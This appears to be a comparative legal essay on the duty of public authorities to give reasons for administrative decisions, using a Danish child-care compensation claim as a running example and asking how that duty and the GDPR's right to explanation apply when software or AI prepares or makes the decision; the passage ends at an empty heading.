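# Reasons for administrative decisions: what human officials owe, and what automated systems owe

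## What counts as a reason, and what counts as an explanation?

The duty to give reasons is a rule of administrative law that requires a public authority to tell a person why it made an administrative decision about them. An administrative decision settles a particular person's rights, benefits or duties, such as a decision to refuse a visa. Most legal systems have some version of the duty. Danish lawyers call the statement of reasons a *begrundelse*, German lawyers a *Begründung* and French lawyers a *motivation*. The duty developed when human officials made these decisions. Authorities now use software to prepare many of them and to make some of them entirely, and scholars disagree about whether authorities owe the same reasons for these decisions.

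Section 87 of Denmark's Child's Act, reprinted for applicants in Gentofte Kommune's *Pjece om tabt arbejdsfortjeneste efter barnets lov § 87*, makes a good test case. It requires a municipality to make up the lost earnings of people who care at home for a child under 18 with a substantial and permanent impairment or a serious chronic or long-term illness, provided that the child's condition makes care at home necessary. Parent A, an imaginary applicant, claims the benefit, and the municipality refuses because the child's illness is not "serious". The Danish word is *indgribende*, closer to "far-reaching", and applying it to a particular child takes judgement.

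Real cases look much like this one. In decision C-25-02, Ankestyrelsen, the Danish appeals board for social cases, refused compensation to the mother of a premature baby because nobody had established that the baby had a serious chronic or long-term illness. Premature babies do run a higher risk of complications from infections, and it made sense for this one to stay at home for some months after maternity leave, but the board held that neither fact was enough. A decision in the state's legal database, Retsinformation (2011), gave three weeks' compensation to the parent of a girl with a cleft palate because her congenital condition made a throat operation necessary, a child of her age needs a parent in hospital, and a specialist centre wanted her at home for two weeks afterwards on a soft diet.

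Both decisions contain a statement of reasons, which is the authority's account of the facts, the law and the link between them that support its decision. A paper on writing statutes as computer code, *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), uses nearly the same definition. The link is the part officials most easily leave out. Ankestyrelsen's *At skrive en afgørelse* (2020), a handbook for caseworkers (the officials who decide individual cases), includes a model letter refusing a companion for concerts and football matches to someone with a congenital brain disorder. The letter first sets out the facts that count against the applicant, who shops alone in familiar stores and takes the bus to work, and then the legal conditions. It connects the two by explaining that a person who can get about alone locally, and whose remaining needs are for trained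 social support, falls outside the companion scheme. It also responds to the applicant's argument that the matches bring great joy, stating that the authority considered this and did not find it decisive.

### Legal and causal explanations

A statement of reasons gives a legal explanation, an account of why the law and the facts justify the outcome. A causal explanation describes what actually produced the outcome, whether in an official's mind or in a model.

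If a caseworker refused Parent A, the legal explanation might be that the child's illness is not "serious" because it responds to treatment and leaves daily life mostly intact. The causal explanation might include a colleague's refusal of a similar file last month, a strict team leader and a long afternoon. If a model produced the refusal, the legal explanation could be the same word for word, but the causal explanation would concern inputs and weights. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the usual forms of explanation for a model's output, using credit scoring as the example. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. It might, for example, attribute 40 per cent of the refusal to the lack of hospital stays. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different, for example that the model would have recommended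 approval if the child had spent ten more nights in hospital. Both statements could be true of the model, and Parent A would still not know why hospital nights bear on whether an illness is serious in law.

Górski concludes that people need justification from an authority or a bank, and borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (the grounds for it). Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a judgment. Slosser (2022) makes the same comparison for public administration in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, arguing that the caseworker is a black box too, since the law has never asked how a caseworker's brain produced a refusal, and that demanding to see a model's mathematics misunderstands what reasons are for.

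The comparison with neurons is correct but incomplete. It leaves out the considerations that the official actually weighed, which sit between the brain and the legal argument and sometimes matter legally. Borgerrådgiveren (2016), the Citizens' Adviser of Copenhagen, instructs municipal staff that reasons must always give a true and adequate account of the considerations that led to the decision. In the Danish textbook *Forvaltningsret*, Rønsholdt (2006) divides the requirement in two. Reasons are "objectively" correct if they can lawfully support the decision, and "subjectively" correct if they match the facts and rules to which the authority really gave weight. Allerød municipality failed the second test when it refused someone a pitch for a hot-dog stand without disclosing that it had made the choice by chance. Folketingets Ombudsmand, the Danish parliamentary ombudsman, criticised the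 omission.

There are two tests for a stated reason. It is legally sufficient if it would lawfully support the outcome, whether or not it helped produce it. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. Danish law requires officials to report their considerations faithfully, but not the brain processes underlying them. It is not obvious that a model has considerations at all. It has inputs and learned weights, and an input is not by itself a consideration. If Parent A's postcode tipped the score, a letter citing mild symptoms would be legally sufficient but unfaithful, even if nobody lied.

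### What reasons are for

Whether that matters depends on the purpose of giving reasons. Ankestyrelsen's handbook lists four purposes, which are to inform the citizen fully, to help ensure a sound basis for the decision, to let the citizen consider a complaint, and to let the appeals body assess the result. Equal treatment and respect for the person also belong on the list.

Legally sufficient reasons give people much of what they need to understand and challenge a decision. If the letter explains that the medical evidence shows no lasting limitation, Parent A can ask a specialist for a fuller report, and the caseworker's state of mind hardly matters. Slosser bases the case for legal explanation on this use. But when the stated ground is not the real one, an applicant can end up appealing against the wrong ground. In a 1995 ombudsman case that Rønsholdt reports, a municipality refused to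 subsidise a typewriter because typewriters were ordinary consumer goods. The appeals body upheld the refusal on another ground, that a typewriter would make life at home easier but not by enough to count as an aid under the statute. The municipality then told the ombudsman that it had had the second ground in mind all along. The ombudsman could not establish which ground was the real one, but held that if it was the second, the first letter deserved severe criticism because the applicant had been left to argue against a ground that had played no part in the decision.

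A court's powers determine how much judicial review depends on truthful reasons. In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and colleagues from other countries discuss an imaginary case in which an authority refuses Ms Tramp a kiosk licence on the advice of an AI program. Zußner explains that in Austria the administrative court would decide her application itself and give its own reasons. Such a court can remedy an untruthful statement of reasons by replacing the decision. A court that checks only legality has a harder task when the authority has discretion, meaning that the law lets it choose between lawful outcomes, because the same refusal may be lawful on one motive and unlawful on another. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that in American administrative law, a decision's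 legality depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. A judge who looks only at those reasons will approve a decision whose stated reasons are false but well written. Rønsholdt therefore ranks a sham reason as a more serious defect than a missing one, which anybody can spot.

Having to give reasons should also make officials decide more carefully. An official who must explain a refusal in writing has a motive to read the file properly, and may abandon a refusal they cannot explain. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* treats this as a partial remedy for the public's inability to watch its agents while they decide. Legal sufficiency is too weak a test for this purpose, because a skilled drafter can find sufficient grounds for many outcomes after the decision is made. The reasons have to constrain the decision, so that the outcome would have been different if no good ground had been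 available. Rønsholdt argues that leaving out reasons that must accompany a decision is the kind of fault that can affect the outcome, but that failing to supply them on a later request is not, because the decision has already been made. Rønsholdt concedes that the prospect of a later request might still make an authority more careful. Unlike a caseworker, a scoring model cannot anticipate such a request, though the people who design it can.

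Treating like cases alike depends less on any single letter. Slosser describes casework as sorting, in which the caseworker asks whether a new applicant looks more like the people who succeeded before or those who failed, and machines are good at sorting. Reasons help if the authority applies the criterion stated in one letter to the next case, so that a claim based on general risk without illness fails for every parent of a premature baby. The stated criterion therefore has to predict outcomes across cases, which is a kind of faithfulness that auditors can test with statistics. Two parents could receive identical paragraphs about severity even if the authority treated one neighbourhood more harshly than another.

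Respect is the vaguest of the purposes. Giving people reasons treats them as able to follow an argument and answer it. A knowingly false reason fails to do this, even if the decision is correct and the recipient never finds out, so respect requires honesty, though not much detail. It may require more than that, since Slosser accepts that people might be content with a standard paragraph from a human but reject the same words from a machine.

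### Kinds of system, and who decides

Some machines can meet these demands far more easily than others. In fixed-rule software, people write the conditions and the program applies them. Katrin Nyman-Metcalf, writing on Estonia alongside Zußner and Wang, describes a system that checks forestry notifications against the law and passes any problem case to an official for the full procedure. The Tallinn Administrative Court found in December 2022 that this system could not exercise discretion, and added that a failure to pick out a problem case would have been a ground for ruling against the authority. With such software, the same sentence can give both the legal and the causal explanation, such as "the child is 19 and the limit is 18". This holds only if the programmers read the law correctly, and a term like "serious" would first have to be turned into a list of conditions by somebody.

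Statistical models use patterns in past cases to assess new ones, usually by producing a score or an estimate. A trained reader can follow the simpler models, such as logistic regression, which combines weighted inputs in a formula. Large neural networks are too complicated to follow, so analysts approximate their behavior, for instance by fitting a simpler model to their outputs for cases similar to the one being explained.

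A model's arithmetic can sometimes serve as a legal explanation. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Vurderingsstyrelsens begrundelser i det nye ejendomsvurderingssystem* (2021) reviewed the letters that Denmark's valuation agency planned to send, covering some 1.7 million homes. Each letter sets out the property's valuation in four steps: a price per square metre from comparable sales, adjustments for matters such as distance to the coast and year of construction, multiplication by the weighted floor area, and any special circumstances. The ombudsman reviewed a fictitious example before launch and judged the templates adequate overall, but observed that an owner could not find out where a figure of 0.84 for the shape of the plot came from. The arithmetic works as an explanation here because the legal question is about a price and the inputs are things that a human valuer would also consider, whereas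 the seriousness of a child's illness has no such natural scale.

A language model could write Parent A a refusal in exactly the form that Ankestyrelsen recommends. Górski expects such models to turn case data and the output of technical explanation tools into justifications that seem convincing, but warns that they also present false information as fact. Górski therefore proposes supporting them with a layer of logical rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) similarly translates statutory requirements into formal constraints and tests explanations against them. Such checks can catch a legally deficient letter, but they cannot establish that the grounds in the letter produced the decision. A well-argued refusal used to be some evidence that a person had thought about the case, but now a language model can write one without anyone having done so.

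The other distinction is between fully automated and AI-assisted decisions. A fully automated decision involves no meaningful human participation, as when a system receives Parent A's application and issues a refusal. In an AI-assisted decision, an official decides with a score, recommendation or draft from an AI system. The causal explanation then has two parts, what produced the system's output and what the official did with it, and a letter that covers only one is incomplete. Górski compares the situation to a judge hearing an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge cannot merely record that an expert has decided. Ms Tramp's authority did roughly that when it adopted the program's negative opinion and added only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest. If an official signs whatever the system proposes, the decision is in substance fully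 automated, even though it is formally AI-assisted. Fink and Finck (2022) conclude in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* that the European Union's duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when officials rely on AI, but that several aspects of it remain unclear.

### Three possible answers

An authority that uses a machine could have the same duty to give reasons as a human official, a heavier one or a lighter one. Slosser argues for the human standard, "no more, no less", but admits that this could entrench human reasons that are already too thin. One argument for a heavier duty is that a flaw in a model recurs in every case it affects. Another is that fuller explanations are more feasible for machines, since engineers can rerun a model with a single input changed, which nobody can do with an official. A lighter duty has some appeal for bulk decisions on undisputed facts, where a template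 and a right to human review might protect people well enough.

The best answer depends a good deal on facts. One is whether officials' letters report how they actually decided. If the letters seldom do, demanding faithful reasons from machines holds them to a standard that people do not meet, and defenders of that demand need to justify the difference. Another is whether having to write reasons changes what officials decide, because a machine that attaches its reasons afterwards would lose that benefit, however good the text. A duty to explain a model is worth little if nobody can tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. The distinction between assisted and automated decisions matters only to the extent that officials depart from what the system proposes. Recipients such as Parent A must also be able to use the reasons. If most cannot, the authority might do more good by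 spending the money on a better appeal instead of a better letter.

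## What reasons must a human official give?

Whether automated systems should owe more or less than human officials depends on what those officials owe. The law has had to settle when officials must give reasons, how much they must say, whether they may add to their reasons later, and whether the reasons they give must be the real reasons for the decision.

### When does an official owe reasons?

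In Denmark, Parent A gets reasons without having to ask. Sections 22 to 24 of the Danish Public Administration Act require an authority to attach reasons to a written decision unless the decision gives the party everything they asked for. Section 39(1) of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act similarly requires an authority that decides in writing to give the main facts and legal grounds for its decision. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons part of a right to good administration. Those two articles govern the EU's own institutions, so Parent A would rely on the Danish statute against a municipality.

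The United States also has a general duty to give reasons, but it requires little for ordinary refusals. Section 555(e) of the federal Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency that denies a written application to briefly state its grounds, unless the denial explains itself or merely affirms an earlier one. After a formal, trial-like hearing, section 557(c) requires findings, conclusions and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, the American contributors to Zußner and Wang, trace a further duty to the constitutional guarantee of due process, which obliges government to explain adverse actions to the people they affect.

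Judges in the common-law countries never developed a general duty to give reasons, and Australian judges have been the firmest in rejecting one. In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), a civil servant wanted to know why the board had dismissed his appeal over a promotion, and the High Court held that the common law gave him no right to an explanation. Chief Justice Gibbs reasoned that natural justice exists to make decision-making fair, and that it is hard to see how anything done after the decision could affect that (quoted in Pittard 2012). This argument works only if a duty to give reasons has no effect before the decision, but an official who knows from the start that a written explanation is due may read the file differently. Lord Carnwath took roughly this view in the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), where he called reason-giving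 under environmental planning rules an intrinsic part of the procedure.

According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 200*, the High Court confirmed in *Wingfoot v Kocak*, a 2013 case about a medical panel's opinion, that Australia has no freestanding common law duty to give reasons. It also confirmed that an official who owes reasons under a statute owes "no more and no less" than the statute imposes. Statutes now require reasons for many decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, cites a general Australian provision on the content of written reasons, which requires officials to state their findings on the important factual points and identify the evidence for each finding.

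English law also has no general duty to give reasons, but it makes more exceptions. In *Ex parte Doody* (1994), the Home Secretary had set the minimum time that prisoners serving life for murder would spend in custody before the Parole Board could consider releasing them. The House of Lords held that fairness entitled them to his reasons, because a prisoner who knew only the offence and the number of years had virtually no way to tell whether the decision had gone wrong. In *Regina v Civil Service Appeal Board, Ex parte Cunningham* (1991), Lord Donaldson had distinguished two duties. An authority may owe reasons to the individual, and breach of that duty can be enough by itself for a court to set the decision aside. Once a judge has allowed a claim for judicial review to go ahead, the authority must also explain its decision to the court. If it does not, the judge may, but need not, draw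 adverse inferences.

*Dover* extended the reasoning in *Doody* to planning. The council's planning committee had approved 521 homes and a retirement village in a protected part of the Kent Downs, although its officers had advised a limit of 365 homes. In 2013 ministers had repealed the general duty to give reasons for granting permission, calling it burdensome, but environmental regulations still required reasons in this case. The UK Supreme Court added that the common law would have required them anyway, because the public was divided, the scheme departed from important policies, and the committee had disagreed with its officers, so nobody could infer its reasons from their report. A Court of Appeal judge had worried in a similar case that such duties would deter public-spirited volunteers. Lord Carnwath replied that councillors need rational grounds for their decisions anyway, and that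 the only question is when they must disclose them. He conceded that the boundaries of the duty remain somewhat uncertain.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar position in *Baker* (1999), holding that fairness can require written reasons when a decision matters greatly to the person affected. A Jamaican woman with Canadian-born children had been refused permission to apply for residence without leaving the country. The Court accepted an immigration officer's internal notes as the reasons for the refusal. It then found the notes hostile enough to suggest bias, which a more polished letter written for her might have hidden.

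### How much must the official say?

The usual English test comes from the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a Romany Gypsy, had lived for years without planning permission in a mobile home on Green Belt land, which policy protects from building. A planning inspector granted her permission because he found that her status as a Gypsy, her serious ill-health and the lack of any other site together amounted to the "very special circumstances" required by the policy. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission because it wanted a much fuller analysis, but the Lords restored it.

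Lord Brown wrote that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", including how it resolved any issue of law or fact. Reasons can be brief and leave out minor considerations. A challenger must also show that the defect in the reasons caused substantial prejudice. Lord Brown accepted that other inspectors might have decided against Mrs Porter, but saw "no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

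The committee in *Dover* left much of its reasoning unexplained. Its minutes recorded a belief that effective screening could minimise the harm to the landscape, but its officers had advised that screening would be largely ineffective. Some members feared that a smaller scheme would not be viable. The council's economic advisers thought it would be, and nobody explained why the developer's view was better. The court quashed the permission because the available information left genuine doubt about what the committee had decided and why.

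In Canada, the standard for reasons rises with the stakes for the individual. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Minister of Citizenship and Immigration v. Alexander Vavilov* (2019). Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies who were posing as Canadians, and he did not know who they really were. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The court held that she could not reasonably apply the exception to a child whose parents had no diplomatic privileges and immunities. It also restated the whole approach to reasons, requiring officials to justify their use of power "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to it" (quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II*). LexisNexis' *Judicial review* notes that the potential impact on the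 individual is one of the factors that determine whether a decision is reasonable.

The Supreme Court of Canada has since applied this to deportation. In *Mason v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a tribunal had not addressed the argument that its reading of the law would allow deportation for any violent act, even a schoolyard fight. Mondaq's *Reasonableness prevails but it's starting to look like correctness* concludes that the tribunal had to give fuller reasons because the stakes were high. In *Pepa*, a tribunal's reading meant that people could lose the right to appeal a removal order before anyone had issued it. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* explains that the court faulted the tribunal for, among other things, failing to justify the decision in light of its effect on Ms Pepa.

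English planning law rejects this approach. Lord Bridge held in 1991, and Lord Brown repeated in *Porter*, that the standard does not depend on the importance of the matter. Only the amount of detail varies, depending on the issues in dispute. The two positions may differ less than they seem to, since important cases tend to have more disputed issues, but they do differ in a simple case with grave effects. If Parent A's claim depended on a single medical fact, a judge following *Porter* could be satisfied with a sentence about that fact, while a Canadian judge might also want to see that the authority had understood what a refusal would do to the family.

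Legal systems also differ on the reasons required for discretionary decisions. In Germany, an authority that exercises discretion must disclose the considerations behind its choice, and section 24 of the Danish Act similarly requires the main considerations. When a rule permits several outcomes, citing the rule explains very little. English planning law gives the challenger less help, which may make officials with the most discretion the hardest to challenge successfully. According to Lord Bridge, if a decision was essentially discretionary and left no defined issue of law or fact unresolved, the challenger must show that a gap in the reasons raises substantial doubt about whether the decision rested on relevant grounds.

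Longer reasons have drawbacks. Lord Bridge did not want the duty to become a test of drafting skill. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives an example of what defensive drafting can lead to in US rule-making. Changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years and produced a 200-page preamble, where the statute calls for a "concise general statement". A caseworker with forty files cannot work like that, and most applicants would not read reasons that long.

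Suppose that Parent A's daughter is seven and has asthma. This refusal would fail in Denmark, and ought to fail under *Porter* too:

> We refuse your application for compensation for lost earnings under section 87 of the Child's Act. After an overall assessment of the case, including the medical information, we do not find that your child's illness is serious within the meaning of the Act.

This one should pass:

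> We refuse your application for compensation for lost earnings. Section 87 of the Child's Act covers a child whose long-term illness is serious and makes care at home necessary. We accept that your daughter's asthma is long-term. The hospital wrote on 3 March that daily medicine keeps it under control, and the school has recorded six days' absence since August. You told us that night attacks often leave you unable to work the next day. The hospital's notes mention two such attacks this year. We have given weight to this, and to her otherwise attending school and playing sport, and we do not consider the illness serious. If the attacks are more frequent than the notes show, you can send us a statement from her specialist.

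The first letter states a rule and a conclusion but gives no reasoning to connect them. "Not serious" just negates the statutory condition, so Parent A cannot tell whether the municipality doubted the diagnosis, overlooked the night attacks or believes that asthma never counts. The second letter is still short, but it identifies the dispute, which is how often the attacks happen and how much they matter, and shows how the caseworker resolved it. Parent A can correct the number of attacks, or accept it and argue that the caseworker set the bar for "serious" too high.

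The second letter might still be wrong, because two attacks a year could be enough on a proper reading of the Act. Whether its reasons are adequate is a separate question from whether they are correct. Brandes notes that the EU's Court of Justice likewise treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, distinct from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

### May the authority supply reasons later?

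Suppose the municipality sends the first letter, Parent A complains, and the municipality's lawyer writes the second letter in reply. The second letter gives after-the-fact reasons, meaning reasons written after the authority decided.

American courts are the most insistent that reasons offered after a decision come too late. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers keep the full benefit of shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles it thought judges had established. The Supreme Court found that judges had established no such principles. In court, the commission also defended the order by citing its own experience of the industry, but the Supreme Court declined to uphold it on that new ground. A court can judge an order only on the grounds on which the agency based it. When the law leaves a choice to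 an agency, a judge who upholds the decision on a new ground is in effect making that choice.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) applied the principle to a general rule. A federal agency had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts because it doubted that the automatic belts would do much good, but it had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Supreme Court refused to accept explanations that lawyers offered in court and required the agency itself to connect the facts it found with the choice it made.

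In 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security issued a short memorandum ending a programme that shielded from deportation many people who had come to the United States as children. After a judge asked for a better explanation, her successor wrote another memorandum with additional reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court would not consider the new reasons. An agency may elaborate on the reasons it gave at the time, but it must take a new decision if it wants to rely on different ones. According to Brandes's summary, the court justified this rule on the grounds that it keeps agencies accountable and saves litigants and judges from having to deal with reasons that keep changing.

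The outcome then depends on what counts as elaboration. The municipality could say that "not serious" was its ground all along and that the second letter only fills in the details. *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) gives that argument some support. A federal regulator had sent a curt letter refusing an application for a new bank. The Supreme Court allowed the lower court to obtain further explanation from the regulator because the letter had at least indicated the decisive reason. If the municipality's lawyer argued instead that the child did not need care at home, that would be a new ground.

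English courts make a similar distinction. Gordon Anthony, the British contributor to Zußner and Wang, explains that under *Ermakov* a court may admit later evidence that clarifies a decision but not evidence that changes its basis. In *Dover*, the council asked to supply its reasons retrospectively. Lord Carnwath refused, and observed that the council had not even tried to formulate any in the years since it issued the permission. He thought this perhaps showed how difficult it was to reconstruct the committee's real reasons from the minutes. In Canada, a reviewing court may not "fashion its own reasons" to support a decision, a phrase Daly quotes in *One Year of Vavilov*. But Blake points out in *Vavilov at five* that an authority's interpretation of a statute can appear in an earlier decision, or even in the arguments it files in court, as happened in *Vavilov* itself.

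Some European systems allow more room to correct poor reasons. Dutch courts can overlook a defect in the reasons if it did the applicant no harm, or give the authority a deadline to repair its reasons while the case is still running. They can also annul the decision but leave its effects in place once the authority has explained itself properly, so Parent A could win the case and still receive no money. German law lets an authority provide missing reasons during the court proceedings, but these must be the considerations it actually had when it decided. If the decision was discretionary, the authority may extend the reasons it gave, but it cannot supply reasons in court if it gave none before.

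A strict rule against late reasons can waste time if the authority then decides again and reaches the same result. A lenient rule gives the authority less incentive to write a proper letter at the start, and Parent A needs one to decide whether to complain. Leonardo Parona, writing on EU law in the same comparison, says the Court of Justice would probably reject late reasons for this reason. The German compromise is attractive because it lets an honest authority correct a badly written letter, but it assumes that someone can tell the reasons the authority had when it decided from those it thought of later.

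### Must the reasons be the real ones?

American courts usually decline to examine how an official actually reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had set maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards, including how much of the record he had studied and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way, because judges cannot be questioned like this about their judgments and it thought administrators deserved the same respect. It later allowed exceptions, chiefly where a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

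*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was a rare case in which an official's real reasons came to light and a court rejected a legally sufficient reason because it was not faithful to them. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, said he had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents and officials' testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question from the time he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that he had eventually approached the Attorney General himself. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could have supported the question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared to be contrived.

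The decision has limits. The court said judges may not reject a stated reason just because officials also had unstated ones, so an agency that gives one genuine reason and hides another will usually be safe. The challengers also needed an unusual paper trail, which they got without deposing Ross.

Danish law is stricter, at least on paper. Under the rule of truthful reasons that Rønsholdt describes, leaving out an important consideration is itself a fault. Suppose the caseworker wrote the good letter about asthma because a manager had ordered staff to refuse all borderline claims until the new budget year. In Denmark the letter would be defective even if every sentence in it were true. An American judge would accept it unless something like the manager's email came to light. But a breach can be hard to prove in Denmark too, because the ombudsman works mainly from the file and the authority's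 answers. In the typewriter case, the ombudsman could not establish which ground was the real one. In both countries a reason is defective if it can be shown to be false, but an official who leaves nothing in writing can probably evade either duty.

### What no official has to explain

Even the Danish rule requires much less than a causal account of the caseworker's thinking. The caseworker need not explain why two night attacks seemed few, or whether the answer would have been different without the hospital's letter. Most caseworkers could not reliably answer such questions. *Morgan* goes further and protects officials from being asked most of them. In *Porter*, Lord Brown wanted to know what had persuaded the inspector, but he was content to learn it from the inspector's own decision letter.

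It is unclear what a causal account of a committee's decision would describe. The council in *Dover* relied on the recorded views of three members who had spoken for the scheme, and the court objected that it was uncertain whether the majority shared them. The law required the reasoning of the committee as a whole. But councillors who vote the same way may do so for different reasons, so there may have been no single line of reasoning that led to the permission.

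## What does the law add or remove when a machine decides?

If a Danish municipality lets a program refuse Parent A's claim, it must still give the statement of reasons required by sections 22 to 24 of the Public Administration Act, which apply whether a person or a program prepared the letter. Most of the special rules on automated decisions add to an ordinary duty of this kind. Many of them are in data protection law, so they bind banks and phone companies as well as public authorities. They also require something different from what administrative lawyers call reasons. A few rules instead let an authority explain less because it used a machine.

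### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. A public authority will normally need such a law. Parent A's claim also involves a child's medical records, and for health data Article 22(4) requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

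The duty to explain comes mainly from Article 15(1)(h), which lets someone subject to a fully automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information, without being asked, when they obtain a person's data. There is usually no decision to explain at that stage, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads those two articles as concerning the system's general logic.

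Scholars disagreed for years about whether any of this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that recital 71 of the GDPR suggests such a right, but that recitals only guide the interpretation of EU legislation and are not binding by themselves. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have settled much of this disagreement.

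In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, a bank had refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that only the bank had made a decision. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* emphasises the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank, which might have, did not know how the score was calculated.

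Under the ruling, if an authority buys scores from an outside supplier and its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the supplier may have made the decision for the purposes of the GDPR. The position is less clear when a municipality runs its own model, because *SCHUFA* concerned two separate organisations. The question then is whether the caseworker is really involved in the decision. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

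The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose when a phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had given CK little beyond a score and the statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In 2019 a federal court held that this was insufficient. Its decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered that the agency had already complied, so CK went to court again.

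The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer. The court had reason to want a check, because the information sent to CK showed very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had judged her unable to afford €10 a month.

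The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise, easily understood form. It must also explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to her.

A formula fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list was therefore a poor guide to what CK herself should receive. An organisation that uses a complicated model must still find a simple way to explain it, and under the judgment it has little excuse if it cannot.

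The CJEU suggested that one way to do so is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A national court could find this kind of counterfactual explanation sufficient. Telling Parent A that ten more hospital nights would have changed the result would be useful if the file had miscounted the nights. But it would do little to explain the "principles" behind the refusal, and since many different changes might reverse the result, the organisation could choose which one to mention. The CJEU said only that a national court could accept such an explanation for profiling of this kind, so an authority would be unwise to treat it as sufficient everywhere.

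The CJEU states at one point in the judgment that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the system used that data. The release does not bind the court, but its fuller test fits the judgment as a whole better, because a list of inputs could hardly explain a procedure.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A municipality therefore cannot refuse an explanation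 merely because its contract with a software supplier promises secrecy.

### Does this exceed the human duty?

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. American courts usually require less of officials, whose thinking *Morgan* largely protects from questioning. The requirement resembles the Danish rule of truthful reasons but goes further, since a Danish caseworker need not explain how each piece of information affected the result.

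In other respects the GDPR requires less. An organisation could truthfully explain that age and address produced a score without showing that either was a good reason for it, so Article 15 entitles people to a causal explanation but not a legal one. A public authority must give both, because its ordinary duty to give reasons still applies. A private company such as Dun & Bradstreet has no such duty, which may be why people expect so much from data protection law.

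The explanation can also arrive too late. A Danish statement of reasons comes with the refusal, but Parent A has to request the GDPR explanation. The municipality then has a month to answer, or up to three in complicated cases. Parent A has only four weeks to complain about the refusal, so they may have to complain before learning how the model worked.

The CJEU also based its reasoning partly on rights that do not automatically apply to public authorities. It described the explanation as a way to use the rights in Article 22(3) to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) covers decisions based on contract or consent. Where legislation authorises the automated decision, as it normally would for a public benefit, the GDPR leaves the safeguards to that legislation. The right to an explanation should still apply, because Article 15(1)(h) is not limited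 to decisions based on contract or consent, and recital 71 calls for an explanation "in any case". But Parent A's right to have a person reconsider the case would depend on what the Danish parliament had provided.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal to change Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states no longer included the change.

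### France and Canada

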